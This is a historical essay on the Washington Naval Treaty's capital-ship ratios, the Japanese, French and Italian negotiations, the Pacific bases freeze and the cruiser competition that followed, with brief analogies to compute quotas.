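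Because the two navies agreed on how much superiority an attacker needs, a compromise was harder to reach. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, Japan is safe only with more than two-thirds of American strength, and the United States can attack only if Japan has less. No ratio could therefore satisfy both navies. The American plan drawn up after the treaty called for a force at Hawaii 50 per cent stronger than the Japanese navy. At 10:6, this force would take nine of America's ten units and leave one for the Atlantic. At 10:7, it would take ten and a half, more than the United States had.

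Two countries that want only to defend their own coasts do not have this problem. If an attacker needs a 3:2 advantage, Japan and the United States would both have been safe at home with any ratio between 2:3 and 3:2. But the United States had promised to defend the Philippines, which required it to send a fleet to Japan's side of the Pacific. American officers regarded this as defence, but to the Japanese it looked the same as an attack on Japan. It could easily have become one, since American plans went on to a blockade of the home islands.

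Japan also defined defence broadly. Its 1918 strategy was to capture the American naval base on Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, and then have its fleet wait for the Americans. A force "insufficient to attack" Hawaii or California could still take American territory near Japan. Unequal shares can be based on what each party needs for defence only if the parties agree on what each is defending. Compute quotas would raise a further difficulty, because it is far from clear that a party with fewer chips could defend itself against one with more.

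### How far to trust the sums

Much of the evidence for the Japanese plan came from Tsushima, and it was weaker than it looked. Akiyama's orders called for torpedo attacks on the Russians before the main battle, but the Russian fleet entered the straits undiscovered and the attacks never took place. Japan won without the step meant to make up for smaller numbers. In later war games, Japanese officers repeatedly tried to wear down an American fleet on its way west. Zimm says they never managed to find it and predict its route in time to concentrate their attacks.

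American war games were discouraging too, since a direct advance to the Philippines could end in disaster even at 10:6. Each navy's games seemed to show that its share was too small. Staff officers who want more ships have a reason to read the results that way, though both plans may indeed have been bad.

History offers little support for a fixed 3:2 rule. The U.S. Naval Institute (1937) published a count of 99 naval battles, of which the attacker won 80. In the 78 battles with reliable numbers, the smaller side won 43, which suggests that a modest advantage in numbers was a poor guide to who would win. The count is not a fair test of the Japanese premise, however, because the side that attacks in a battle may be defending its country in the war, as Japan planned to do.

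The quality of the ships mattered at least as much as a few percentage points of tonnage. The treaty gave Britain and the United States equal ceilings, but in 1925 the American Naval War College calculated that at long range the British battle line had between three and six times the fighting strength of the American one, because British guns could shoot further.

Zimm reconstructs the college's method for the United States and Japan, using its data from 1936. The Americans had 160 heavy guns to Japan's 96, exactly 10:6. If the ships were equal, the square law implies that Japan's line would at first lose 2.8 per cent of its strength for every 1 per cent the Americans lost, or 2.0 per cent at a ratio of 10:7. The college's method gives about 4 per cent at the middling ranges the Americans preferred, where their armour worked best, and about 2 per cent at long range. The Japanese ships were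 faster and could probably have kept the range long. Range alone could therefore help Japan more than the increase from 60 to 70 per cent that it was asking for.

The college's figures and the ratio both left out torpedoes and aircraft. The American commentary of 1922 warned that Japan was building submarines that could cross the Pacific, operate off the American west coast for a month and return without refuelling. Submarines and land-based aircraft suited the defender particularly well because they could attack a fleet long before it met any battleships. The treaty did not limit their numbers, so Japan could add to its defences without changing its ratio.

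The 3:2 premise also concerned a single battle early in a war. Katō Kanji argued that the United States had the industry to build a much larger fleet once fighting began, so Japan needed a large navy in peacetime and a quick victory. Twenty years later, Japan's leaders faced the same problem. On 1 November 1941, according to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the navy minister told them that with the existing ratio the navy had a very good chance of winning the opening operations and defeating an approaching American fleet, but he was much less confident about a war that went into its third year. No peacetime ratio of warships could have removed that worry, because it was about how many ships each country could build during the war.

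Bases were probably the biggest omission. The 1922 commentary estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight, after which the American battle fleet, however large, would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii. It dismissed the whole argument over 10:6 and 10:7 as "a cloud of dust". That goes too far, since the Americans could have captured or built new bases, and the commentary itself predicted that they would regain one in about three years. But a secure base at Guam would have helped an American offensive more than another battleship or two. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, had also concluded that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than the exact ratio, and was prepared to trade one for the other.

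## What Japan received for accepting 60 per cent

Katō Tomosaburō accepted the 60 per cent ratio in mid-December 1921, after a month of bargaining. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build up most of their bases in the western Pacific, and Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping. Japan also gave up its alliance with Britain for a looser agreement among four powers.

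### Katō's reasons

Long before the conference, Katō doubted that Japan could win a naval building race with the United States. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget committee that, if Japan tried to compete, "we are simply not up to it". Asada, in his chapter for Goldstein and Maurer, traces this view to the First World War. Katō had concluded from the war that industry and trade decided long conflicts, so a fleet larger than Japan's economy could support would not make the country safe.

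He also thought that avoiding war with the United States by diplomacy was "the essence of national defence". Hughes's plan astonished him, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept it, mainly for the sake of relations with America.

Katō had unusual freedom to act on this. In July 1921 a navy committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent, and he ignored it. The Prime Minister, Hara Kei, had chosen him to lead the delegation because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy. At Washington Katō overruled his chief naval expert, Katō Kanji, and used a direct line to his deputy in Tokyo to secure the government's approval.

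### A month of bargaining

On 17 November Katō told Japanese reporters that 70 per cent was absolutely necessary. A few hours later he called them back and asked only for something "slightly greater than" 60. Hughes refused, and the talks stalled for a fortnight.

On 1 December Katō suggested to Arthur Balfour, head of the British delegation, that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands. He said the Japanese public felt threatened by reports of American spending in Guam and the Philippines. Balfour asked whether an agreement on the islands would help Katō defend the 60 per cent ratio at home. Katō said it would, and let Balfour tell Hughes.

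The three men met the next day. An American diplomat read from the minutes at a State Department meeting in 1936, which Robert Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. According to the minutes, Katō said he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent but did not want to argue about technicalities. He asked the others to suggest how he could justify a lower figure to his own people. He said it would help if the United States added no fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. Japan would do the same in Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores and Oshima. He warned that even then he would find 60 per cent difficult to accept.

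Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He suggested, as a personal idea, a weaker arrangement in which a country that wanted to fortify a Pacific island would notify the other country, which could then end the whole naval agreement. If the United States fortified Guam, for example, Japan would be free to build ships. Hughes would consider a freeze on fortifications only if Japan also accepted his naval plan and a four-power treaty on the Pacific.

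The Japanese government was ready for such a package. About a week into December, Ambassador Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Uchida had briefed the Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the Emperor. Uchida said the government had taken the decision on the ratio away from the naval experts and would settle it as part of a larger agreement. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70 per cent, and none of them brought up the issue.

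Hawaii was the last obstacle to a freeze on Pacific bases. The Japanese army and navy ministries wanted the freeze to cover it, but on 10 December Katō advised Tokyo that this would cause another deadlock. Five days later Hughes announced the terms. Japan accepted the ratio and kept the *Mutsu*, and the three powers froze their Pacific bases, with exceptions that included Hawaii.

### What the codebreakers read

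Hughes had been reading some of Japan's telegrams. A secret American bureau in New York, known as the Black Chamber, had broken the Japanese diplomatic codes, and its head, Herbert Yardley, sent the decoded messages to Washington. According to the US Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages within a few months.

The most revealing telegram was one that Tokyo sent to its delegation on 28 November. According to Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, it told the delegates to avoid a "clash" with Britain and the United States and set out four positions in order of preference:

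1. a ratio of 10:7
2. a ratio of 10:6.5
3. a ratio of 10:6, with Japan keeping the *Mutsu* in place of the older *Settsu*, and an agreement to reduce or freeze Pacific fortifications
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegates were to avoid if possible.

Historians disagree about how much this helped Hughes. The NSA's *Yardley and Yap* credits Yardley's bureau with showing the Americans that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for. Markle thinks the telegrams mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. The dates support Markle's view, since Hughes told Warren on 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its instructions, that he would stand by his original proposal. Warren's own conversations in Tokyo also suggested that Japan would give way, and the deciphered messages were between a day and two weeks old when Hughes received them. Still, holding out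 in December must have been easier if he knew that Japan's negotiators had orders not to let the talks collapse.

In *The American Black Chamber*, Yardley connects his Distinguished Service Medal with his work for the conference (Yardley, 1931). The medal is good evidence that the War Department valued the telegrams, but not that they changed the terms.

The final terms suggest that American access to the telegram made little difference. Japan got its third position almost exactly, but a negotiator who had read the telegram and wanted the most from Japan would have held out for the fourth. Hughes may have received it too late, or he may have thought the *Mutsu* and the bases were minor concessions for an agreement that Japan could defend at home.

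The telegrams could also mislead. The navy had held to the figure of 70 per cent since 1907, but Markle infers from the telegrams that the delegation in Washington, rather than Tokyo, came up with the demand. If Hughes drew the same inference, he underestimated how deeply the navy cared about the figure, though he was right that Tokyo would yield.

On 1 December, Katō warned Tokyo by telegram that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan below 60 per cent. Japan would probably also have neither the British alliance nor a freeze on American bases. He thought this worse than any outcome under discussion, which helps explain why he settled.

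### The *Mutsu* exchange

Hughes's list treated the *Mutsu* as unfinished. At the meeting of 2 December Katō replied that she had steamed 500 miles under her own power, had entered service two days earlier and was about to join the fleet. Scrapping a new battleship would be very hard to explain in Japan, where public donations had covered much of her cost, according to the American commentary of 1922 in Teaching American History.

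The three delegates took up the question again on 12 December at Hughes's house. According to the naval history website Navy General Board, Hughes said that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would "have to build". Each power then exchanged older ships for newer ones. The tonnages below come from the treaty, except the *Settsu*'s, which comes from the American commentary.

| Power | Ships added | Tons | Ships given up | Tons | Net change |
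|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | 33,800 | *Settsu* | 20,800 | +13,000 |
| United States | Two of the *West Virginia* class | 65,200 | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 40,000 | +25,200 |
| Britain | Two new ships | 70,000 | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* | 91,500 | −21,500 |

By the treaty's figures, the exchange left Japan with 57.3 per cent of the American fleet's total tonnage, slightly less than the 57.6 per cent it would have had without the exchange.

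Japan lost ground in the most modern ships. The *Mutsu* and her sister ship *Nagato* carried 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. Under Hughes's original plan, Japan and the United States would each have kept one ship with such guns, and Britain none. After the exchange that let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States had three, Japan two and Britain two. Katō kept a popular ship but gave up equality with the Americans in the most powerful type. He needed something to show the Japanese public, so the bargain may still have been sensible for him.

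The exchange also weakened Hughes's principle of a complete halt. The United States finished two ships it had offered to scrap, and Britain designed and began building two new ones.

### The fleets the powers actually kept

The 5:5:3 ratio of the Article IV ceilings did not match the powers' fleets in 1922, or their fleets after they completed the exchanges.

| Power | Fleet in 1922 (tons) | Fleet after the exchanges (tons) | Compared with the American fleet | Ceiling (tons) | Above or below the ceiling |
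|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 (18 ships) | 525,850 (18 ships) | 100% | 525,000 | +850 |
| Britain | 580,450 (22 ships) | 558,950 (20 ships) | 106.3% | 525,000 | +33,950 |
| Japan | 301,320 (10 ships) | 301,320 (10 ships) | 57.3% | 315,000 | −13,680 |

The American, British and Japanese fleets stood at about 5:5.3:2.9. Because building had halted, Japan had only 57 per cent of American tonnage for the rest of the 1920s instead of the agreed 60, a shortfall of less than half a battleship's tonnage.

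The printed texts of the treaty differ on the units for Japan's tonnage. In the transcription of the American text, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the heading "metric tons" appears above the Japanese, French and Italian lists. In the official British text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), it appears only above the French and Italian lists. If the Japanese figures were metric, Japan's fleet would be about 296,600 long tons, or 56.4 per cent of the American one. The British heading is probably right, since the American commentary also gives the *Mutsu* as 33,800 tons in a list where the American and British figures are in long tons.

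The comparison with Britain is less exact. If the British and American methods of measuring tonnage differed as much for Britain's older ships as for a 35,000-ton ship, the older ships would have measured about 6 per cent more by the American method. Britain's fleet would then have been nearly 12 per cent larger than the American one.

### What Article XIX froze

In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their fortifications and naval bases on certain Pacific islands as they were when they signed the treaty.

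| Power | Covered by the freeze | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians | Hawaii, and islands near the coasts of the United States, Alaska (apart from the Aleutians) and the Panama Canal Zone |
| Britain | Hong Kong, and its Pacific islands east of longitude 110° east | Islands near the coast of Canada, Australia and its territories, and New Zealand |
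| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo Islands (which include Okinawa), Formosa and the Pescadores | The main islands of Japan |

The freeze also covered any islands the three powers might later acquire in these areas. Singapore lies at about 104° east, so Britain could still build a major base there. Hughes justified the exemptions by calling the bases in Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and the main islands of Japan defensive, and those in Guam and the Philippines offensive.

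The treaty's definition of "status quo" barred the powers from establishing new fortifications or naval bases in the listed places, adding to the facilities for repairing and maintaining warships, or strengthening the coast defences. It allowed the usual repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment. The article set no limit on the number of ships or troops the powers could station there.

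The same rules applied to all three powers but affected them very differently. The freeze stopped Japan from strengthening its outlying islands but exempted its main dockyards, which were far closer to the Philippines than Hawaii was. Hawaii was the nearest place to the Philippines where the United States could develop a base for its battle fleet.

### Bases against ten points of ratio

Katō gave up ten percentage points, which at the American ceiling came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The American planners' rule that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles from its base allows a rough comparison between this tonnage and the bases.

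By that rule, an American fleet of ten units sailing from Hawaii would reach Manila with 5.2. Guam is about 1,500 miles from Manila, so the same fleet sailing from a proper base on Guam would arrive with about 8.5.

| | American fleet based in Hawaii | American fleet based at Guam |
|---|---|---|
| Japan at 60% | 5.2 against 6 | 8.5 against 6 |
| Japan at 70% | 5.2 against 7 | 8.5 against 7 |

By this rule, Japan was better off with 60 per cent and no American base at Guam than with 70 per cent and a base there. The extra ten points would have given Japan one more unit, while the base would have given the United States more than three. The rule was crude, and the sums leave out the Japanese fleet's own, shorter voyage. Including that voyage would weaken Japan by the same proportion in all four cases, so the bases would still matter more than the ratio.

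However, the table compares a freeze with a fully developed base, and Guam had no such base in 1921. Japan obtained a promise that the United States would not build one, and the value of that promise depended largely on whether the Americans would otherwise have done so.

### The end of the British alliance

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and their alliance was due for renewal. The alliance worried the American navy because equality with Britain would mean little if Britain and Japan fought on the same side. Their combined ceilings under the treaty were 840,000 tons, or 1.6 times the American ceiling.

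The Four-Power Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed on 13 December 1921, replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The parties agreed to respect one another's rights over their Pacific islands and to consult if a dispute or an outside threat arose (Directory and Chronicle, *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921*, 1922). None promised to fight for another. Henry Cabot Lodge, who presented the treaty to the conference, said it relied on the "good faith and honest intentions" of its signatories. Balfour, who had helped create the alliance, told the delegates that Britain risked being misunderstood whether it kept the alliance or ended it (both speeches reported in *The Spectator*, 1921).

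Japan therefore exchanged an ally for a promise of consultation, in addition to accepting the ratio. This loss was smaller than it might look, because the alliance was already in doubt. Uchida told the Privy Council that Japan no longer needed it, since Germany and Russia were no longer first-rank powers. He was more concerned that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and isolate Japan. Katō had told Balfour and Hughes on 2 December that a four-power agreement would help him a great deal at home, so he probably counted it among Japan's gains.

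### Did the United States give away too much?

Some American naval writers thought Japan had won the conference. The 1922 commentary called the freeze "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East" and said it left Japan "omnipotent" there. The writer believed that Japanese statesmen and strategists had come to Washington planning to win this concession, and had argued about the ratio to hide this aim.

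He was probably right about the freeze's military effect but wrong that it was Tokyo's real aim. The telegrams that Yardley's bureau deciphered before the conference show that Tokyo was thinking about the strategic situation in the Pacific. But if the freeze had been its real aim, Tokyo would have demanded it from the start. Instead, it listed the freeze third, behind two higher ratios, and was prepared as a last resort to accept Hughes's original terms without it.

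The treaty's defenders replied that the United States had given up bases it was never going to build. Markle thinks Congress would almost certainly not have funded them, so the freeze suited Hughes perfectly and got him the ratio he wanted without a real concession. Such trades are possible when the two sides value the same thing differently, and a country might likewise accept a small compute quota in return for something other than chips.

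American officers were still making the same point in 1936, when Britain suggested renewing only Article XIX. Admiral Standley said it was absurd to talk of fortifying the Philippines after failing to do so for 38 years, and General Embick said the army considered the islands indefensible. Standley overstated the case, because Article XIX had forbidden new fortifications for the last 14 of those years. But the United States had built no major fleet base there in the 24 years before the treaty, when it was free to do so. Congress was trying to cut the navy's budget in 1921, so it was unlikely to start funding one then.

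The defenders are therefore probably right about the 1920s. Their argument is weaker for the 1930s, when a Congress more worried about Japan might have wanted bases that the treaty forbade. Hughes's first idea, to notify Japan and let it leave the agreement, would have kept open the option of building them. Norman Davis, who chaired the 1936 meeting, thought the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got "extreme political instability" instead.

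## France and Italy at 1.75, 1921–1935

Hughes left France and Italy out of the first month of bargaining. On 15 December 1921, the day he announced the terms with Japan, he offered each a ceiling of 175,000 tons, a third of the American or British figure. According to *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, the French delegation had come to Washington expecting parity with Japan. It asked instead for ten new battleships of the largest size, totaling 350,000 tons, which was more than Japan received.

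### How France came to have a third of the American tonnage

Any count of ships in 1921 was bound to hurt France. Before the war it had planned a fleet of 28 modern battleships, but during the war its factories made weapons for the army while the United States, Britain and Japan kept building ships. Joel Blatt, in his chapter on France for Goldstein and Maurer, says the French navy wanted to negotiate from its pre-war position. He retells a story in which a Spanish admiral was willing to limit his fleet based on its strength in some past year, but proposed 1588, the year of the Armada, when a British admiral offered 1921.

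The French figure also depended on Britain, which wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. The Americans had at first given France the same tonnage as Japan. At 315,000 tons each, the two would together have had 105,000 tons more than Britain. With France at 175,000, their total was 490,000, just below Britain's 525,000.

Hughes defended the offer in his letter to Briand, which the Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921) prints in full. He started with France's seven dreadnoughts, modern battleships whose main guns were all heavy and of one size, which totalled about 164,000 tons. The United States was keeping roughly 62 per cent of its own dreadnought tonnage, and the same cut would leave France with 102,000 tons. Counting France's older battleships as well would raise that to 136,000. He was therefore offering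 France at least 39,000 tons more than his own rule allowed.

The rule was not entirely even-handed, because the American total included credit for unfinished ships while the French total left out five battleships that France had begun before the war and then suspended. Each would have displaced about 25,000 tons. Counting them as half built would have brought the first sum to about 140,000 tons, so the offer of 175,000 was still generous relative to existing strength.

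Hughes added that without a treaty the United States and Britain would each soon have more than a million tons, over six times the French total. Under the treaty each would have only three times the French total, so the agreement "really doubles the relative strength" of the French navy. His comparison assumed that Congress and Parliament would pay for all the ships under construction or planned, which was doubtful. He also wrote that it would be "most disappointing" to see France spend hundreds of millions on battleships while America was anxious to help it recover. Blatt reads this as a threat, since the United States was France's largest creditor.

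Briand gave way within two days, but only on capital ships, which he called "attacking ships". He said the French parliament would not accept similar cuts in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, which France needed to defend its coasts and its routes to the colonies.

Briand's concession gave up little that the French navy wanted. More than a year before the conference, the navy had given battleships low priority because it already had more of them than Italy and wanted lighter ships for the Mediterranean. At a defence council in Paris on 26 December, the navy minister said he would not spend "one centime" on the 175,000 tons. Briand regretted that nobody had told him earlier, because he could have traded battleships for other things. He and Albert Sarraut, who led the delegation after him, later explained that the French had feared the conference would apply the battleship ratio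 to every other type of ship. France had asked for battleships it did not intend to build, partly to protect its freedom to build the ships it wanted.

### The French demand for submarines

France then asked for 330,000 tons of cruisers and other light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. The submarine figure was more than double the tonnage France had built or under construction, about 42,000 tons. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked whether the navy really meant to build so much.

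Hughes proposed that the United States and Britain reduce their submarines to 60,000 tons each and that the other three powers keep what they had, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Balfour agreed, but France still insisted on 90,000 tons. Britain then refused to limit the light ships it would need to hunt submarines, so the treaty set no total tonnage for submarines or light ships.

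In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to protect France against a German attack, but the promise lapsed. Blatt thinks France might have accepted limits on light ships and submarines if the two countries had jointly offered to renew the promise in exchange. Such an offer would have given France a difficult choice. Neither government tried this at Washington, and Lloyd George offered little when he later discussed such an exchange with French leaders.

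### Italy's claim to equality

Italy asked for the same ceiling as France, whatever the number. This was ambitious, as Brian Sullivan's chapter on Italy in Goldstein and Maurer shows. In the summer of 1914 the Italian navy had 286,000 tons of warships in service, 42 per cent of the French total. By late 1921, counting ships under construction, it had 351,000 tons to France's 449,000, or 78 per cent. Carlo Schanzer, the head of the Italian delegation, thought equality unrealistic, and his government told him to aim for 90 per cent and settle for 80 if he had to.

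Italy got equality with France because it suited the other delegations. Admiral Alfredo Acton, the Italian naval adviser, told the Americans that parity would keep the French fleet small, and the British that it would keep France weak in the Mediterranean. Schanzer also offered to drop Italy's demand for cuts in the French army if Briand accepted naval parity. Briand asked his own naval adviser, who saw no harm in parity as long as the question of lighter ships stayed open.

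Italy therefore gained even more than France from the departure from existing strength. Hughes's 62 per cent rule would have given Italy roughly 70,000 tons of dreadnoughts. Its ceiling was about two and a half times that, while France's was 1.7 times what the rule would have given France.

France and Italy kept unequal fleets in 1922. The figures below, in metric tons, come from the lists in the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States.

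| | France | Italy | Italy as a share of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | 164,500 (7 ships) | 132,400 (6 ships) | 80% |
| Older battleships | 56,670 (3 ships) | 50,400 (4 ships) | 89% |
| **Total kept in 1922** | **221,170** | **182,800** | **83%** |
| Total without the *Leonardo da Vinci* | 221,170 | 160,300 | 72% |
| Ceiling for replacements | 177,800 | 177,800 | 100% |

The *Leonardo da Vinci* had capsized during the war, and the Italians had raised her but never repaired her, so 72 per cent better reflects the usable fleets. To reach the common ceiling, France would eventually have to give up about 43,000 tons and Italy only 5,000.

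The treaty also let both countries start replacing battleships in 1927, four years before the other powers, and fit heavier guns and thicker armour to their old ones. These rights helped the country with the weaker ships more. Italy later rebuilt four of its dreadnoughts almost completely.

Sarraut accepted equality as a principle but expected it to mean little in practice. France was richer than Italy, and the French navy wanted limits higher than Italy could afford to reach. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, Premier Raymond Poincaré added a reservation that the battleship and carrier ratios did not measure each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other ships.

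### Equal totals and unequal commitments

France objected to parity with Italy because its fleet had more to protect. Briand complained in December 1921 that "people seem to forget" that France was surrounded by three seas: the North Sea, the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. France also had colonies with 60 million inhabitants. In a 1929 memorandum, reported in Papers Past's *France Sets Out Her Naval Needs*, Briand argued that the Italian navy's task was virtually confined to the Mediterranean.

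A ratio compares total fleets, but a country with commitments in several seas cannot use its whole fleet in one of them. Suppose France and Italy have ten equal ships each, and France must keep four in the Atlantic. It then has six ships in the Mediterranean against Italy's ten. To match Italy there, France needs fourteen ships in total. The last column applies Lanchester's square law.

| French total | French ships in the Mediterranean | Italian ships | Result of a battle |
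|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | Italy wins with 8 left |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | Even |
| 14 | 14 | 10 | France wins with 9.8 left |

The third row shows Italy's objection to the French case. If France brings its Atlantic squadron through the Strait of Gibraltar, the extra four ships give it a crushing advantage, so Italy would have to trust France to leave them in the Atlantic. No single ratio makes both countries safe in this example, because a French fleet large enough to be safe when divided would threaten Italy when combined. A limit on the number of ships in each sea would come closer to solving the problem, but it would be hard to enforce in a war.

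In 1921 the French argument was weaker than Briand made it sound. The Versailles Treaty had reduced the German navy to 108,000 tons of active ships, so France did not need many battleships in the north. Its naval planners were thinking mostly about the Mediterranean, where they would have to protect troopships bringing soldiers from North Africa in a war with Germany. The argument became stronger at the end of the decade, when Germany began building "pocket battleships", small ships with unusually heavy guns.

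In 1929 the French government tried to measure naval needs with an index that included each country's seaborne trade. The Evening Post's *Needs of Navies* (1929) gives overall scores of 100 for the British Empire, 42 for the United States, 30 for France and 16 for Japan, with Italy at a third of France's score. The table shows how the index would have divided the combined capital-ship ceiling of 1,715,000 tons.

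| Power | French index | Tonnage by the index | Treaty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 100 | 866,000 | 525,000 |
| United States | 42 | 364,000 | 525,000 |
| France | 30 | 260,000 | 175,000 |
| Japan | 16 | 139,000 | 315,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 87,000 | 175,000 |

France and Britain would have gained from the index, and the other three would have lost. In their memorandum, the French conceded that the index ignored "political realities" and offered it only as a technical reason for refusing Italy parity. The index also measured what each country had to protect but not who might attack. Japan could have proposed an index that gave more weight to distance from friendly ports, or Italy one that gave more weight to dependence on imported fuel, and each would have been about as defensible. Hughes had refused to discuss needs in 1921 because he expected this kind of argument.

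### The British version

Britain made a similar complaint about cruisers. It could accept equality with the United States in battleships, which it expected to concentrate for a battle, but it had to spread its cruisers along the empire's trade routes. The website Weapons and Warfare puts the navy's requirement at seventy cruisers, the number Admiral John Jellicoe recommended after touring the empire in 1919–20. At the Geneva conference of 1927, the British asked for a relatively high limit on total cruiser tonnage and the Japanese for a relatively low one. Time reported that the Americans could have accepted either.

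Britain required a fixed number of cruisers, however few other countries had. A ratio can meet such a requirement only if the total is large enough, and a larger total lets rivals build more too.

Britain eventually had the same trouble with battleships. By the mid-1930s it had to consider war with Japan, Italy and Germany. Matching the Japanese and Italian ceilings would have taken 490,000 of its 525,000 tons, leaving enough for one battleship of the largest size allowed in home waters. Sullivan argues that the treaty had cut the Royal Navy so far that Mussolini could bluff Britain out of a naval confrontation during the Mediterranean crisis of 1935–36. Britain's ceiling was still three times Italy's, so his argument depends on the fact that Britain could not risk sending its whole fleet to the Mediterranean.

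### Refusing more ratios, 1927–1930

France declined to attend the Geneva conference. Its note of 15 February 1927, which the American ambassador, Myron Herrick, sent to Washington, appears in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*. France objected to preserving the existing situation without first working out what each country needed for its security. It proposed giving each navy one total tonnage to divide among types of ship as it liked. This would have suited France, which could have moved its unused battleship tonnage into submarines. It would have been harder on rivals, who could have known France's total and still had little idea what kind of fleet to expect.

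The note also said that five powers should not settle a question affecting every navy. Few countries owned battleships, but nearly all had light ships. A 1924 conference in Rome had already failed to persuade countries outside the Washington treaty to adopt the treaty's principles.

At the London conference of 1930, France and Italy made demands that were almost impossible to reconcile. France reported a fleet of 681,808 tons and asked for 724,479 by 1936 (The Spectator, 1930). Italy said it would accept any limit, "no matter how low", provided no other continental European power exceeded it (*Italy's Naval Needs*, Papers Past). France based its claim on its needs, whereas Italy wanted equality. Italy's modest-sounding offer would have made France either cut its fleet to what Italy could afford or give Italy the right to match it. Italy had itself argued from need at Washington, where Schanzer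 claimed a larger share of submarines because of his country's "special maritime position".

The Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, also asked France not to sign anything that Italy did not sign, according to Time. Neither country accepted the new totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

### The settlement that failed in 1931

British diplomats continued negotiating with the French and Italian governments and announced an agreement on 1 March 1931. France and Italy would build about the same tonnage of new ships each year, roughly 22,000 tons instead of the 40,000 previously considered. France would keep the larger fleet, but by 1936 its lead would consist mostly of old ships (U.S. Naval Institute's *Franco-Italian Naval Accord* (1931)). France could also keep 81,989 tons of submarines. Grandi told a parliamentary committee in Rome that Italy had the advantage in modern ships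 and France in over-age ones (Ashburton Guardian's *The Naval Pact* (1931)).

The compromise separated the ships the two countries had from the ships they would build, so France could say it was still ahead and Italy that it had equality from then on. But the negotiators had not settled whether France could replace its old ships in addition to its equal share of new building. Doing so would make permanent a lead that would otherwise disappear as the old ships wore out.

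By April the two sides were arguing over about 70,000 tons of French replacements, more than three years' building at the agreed rate. These were separate from the battleships allowed under the Washington treaty. According to a London newspaper's account carried in Papers Past's *Henderson's Error*, the British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, had deliberately kept the issue in the background and hoped to settle it while drafting the text. The French said they had told him of their claim and believed Italy had accepted it. In May a member of the House of Commons asked the British naval minister why he had assured the House in March that agreement was complete (Hansard, 1931).

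The French government gave another reason in August, writing that the terms for capital ships conflicted with Japan's reading of the Washington treaty (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the French Government to the Italian Government* (1931)). It proposed a provisional agreement instead. In September, the Italians described this proposal as a radical departure from the March terms (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Italian Government to the French Government* (1931)). The two governments never reached a settlement.

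Without an agreement, Italy built closer to parity than the French had expected. Sullivan calculates that between 1922 and June 1940 France laid down or rebuilt 775,000 tons of warships and Italy 672,000, or 87 per cent of the French total. French planners in 1922 had wanted a 25 per cent lead, which would have held Italy to 80 per cent. Italy spent about 11 per cent more than France on its navy in roughly the same years, despite a much smaller national income. Blatt calls the 1921 deal a parity that meant superiority for France, but that superiority depended on the Italian government being unwilling to spend so heavily.

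### France exceeds its battleship allowance

France did not use its early right to replace battleships until the 1930s. In 1930 the powers agreed to extend the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, but France and Italy could still each build the 70,000 tons they had been allowed to start in 1927 and 1929. The French premier, André Tardieu, said that a "new type of battleship" now obliged France to use some or all of this tonnage (Papers Past's *Naval Conference*). He meant the German pocket battleships.

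France built two fast ships of 26,500 tons, the *Dunkerque* and the *Strasbourg*, which left it 17,000 tons of its allowance. In 1934 Italy began two battleships with an official displacement of 35,000 tons each, using its whole allowance. France began the 35,000-ton *Richelieu* in October 1935 and so went 18,000 tons over its limit. When Britain objected, the French government pointed out that Britain had signed a naval agreement with Germany that June, without French consent, that set aside the Versailles Treaty's limits on the German fleet.

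## Competition in uncapped ships, 1922–1929

The quarrel between France and Britain over submarines left the 1922 treaty without national totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than 8 inches.

Navies that could not build battleships soon competed in cruisers instead. These were fast, lightly armoured ships that scouted for the battle fleet, protected merchant shipping and attacked the enemy's.

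### How the largest cruiser became the usual one

William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, came to think the cruiser limit had been a mistake. In an August 1927 speech, reported in Papers Past's *Much Useful Work*, he said that the maximum tonnage and calibre "tended at once to become standard figures". The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so building a cruiser of 10,000 tons instead of 6,000 cost a navy only extra money. A smaller ship also risked meeting a larger one that could outshoot it. Under a limit on the total, each large cruiser would have left less tonnage for others. A country under a compute cap might likewise put its money into chips the cap did not count.

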